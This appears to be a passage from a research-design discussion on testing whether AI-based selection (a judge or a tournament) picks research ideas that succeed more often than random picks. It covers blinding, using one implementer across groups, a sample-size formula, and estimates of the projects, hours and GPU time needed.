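Proposals should have the same format and similar lengths, and the people or agents who carry them out shouldn't know how the proposals were chosen. Each project should receive the same budget. The researchers should define success in advance, for example as beating an agreed baseline on data not used during development.

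*IdeaScientist* (2026) warns that the results of carrying out an idea depend on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. In the post-training experiments by Si and colleagues, for example, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when the same model implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. The test should therefore use the same implementer for all four groups, and a second implementer should independently repeat some of the projects.

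The number of ideas needed depends on the size of the difference. If the success rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, detecting the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

ideas in each group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 per group. Two such groups would contain 180 projects, about four times as many as the 2025 execution study, and would take about 18,500 hours of work at 103 hours each.

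The joint normal model gives a sense of which differences are plausible. Suppose 30% of a model's ideas would succeed and each method chooses from 20 independent ideas.

| Comparison | Expected success rates | Ideas per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random idea against the choice of a judge with a correlation of 0.4 | 30% and 59% | About 40 |
| Choice of a judge with a correlation of 0.4 against one with 0.5 | 59% and 67% | About 550 |

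A fairly small study could therefore show whether selection helps at all. Showing that a tournament selects better than a single scoring prompt could take 1,100 projects, more than ten times as many, if the tournament raises the correlation only from 0.4 to 0.5. People would need about 113,000 hours to carry out those projects. With 25-minute training runs on eight GPUs, the same comparison would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, not much more than the pre-training search researchers have already run.
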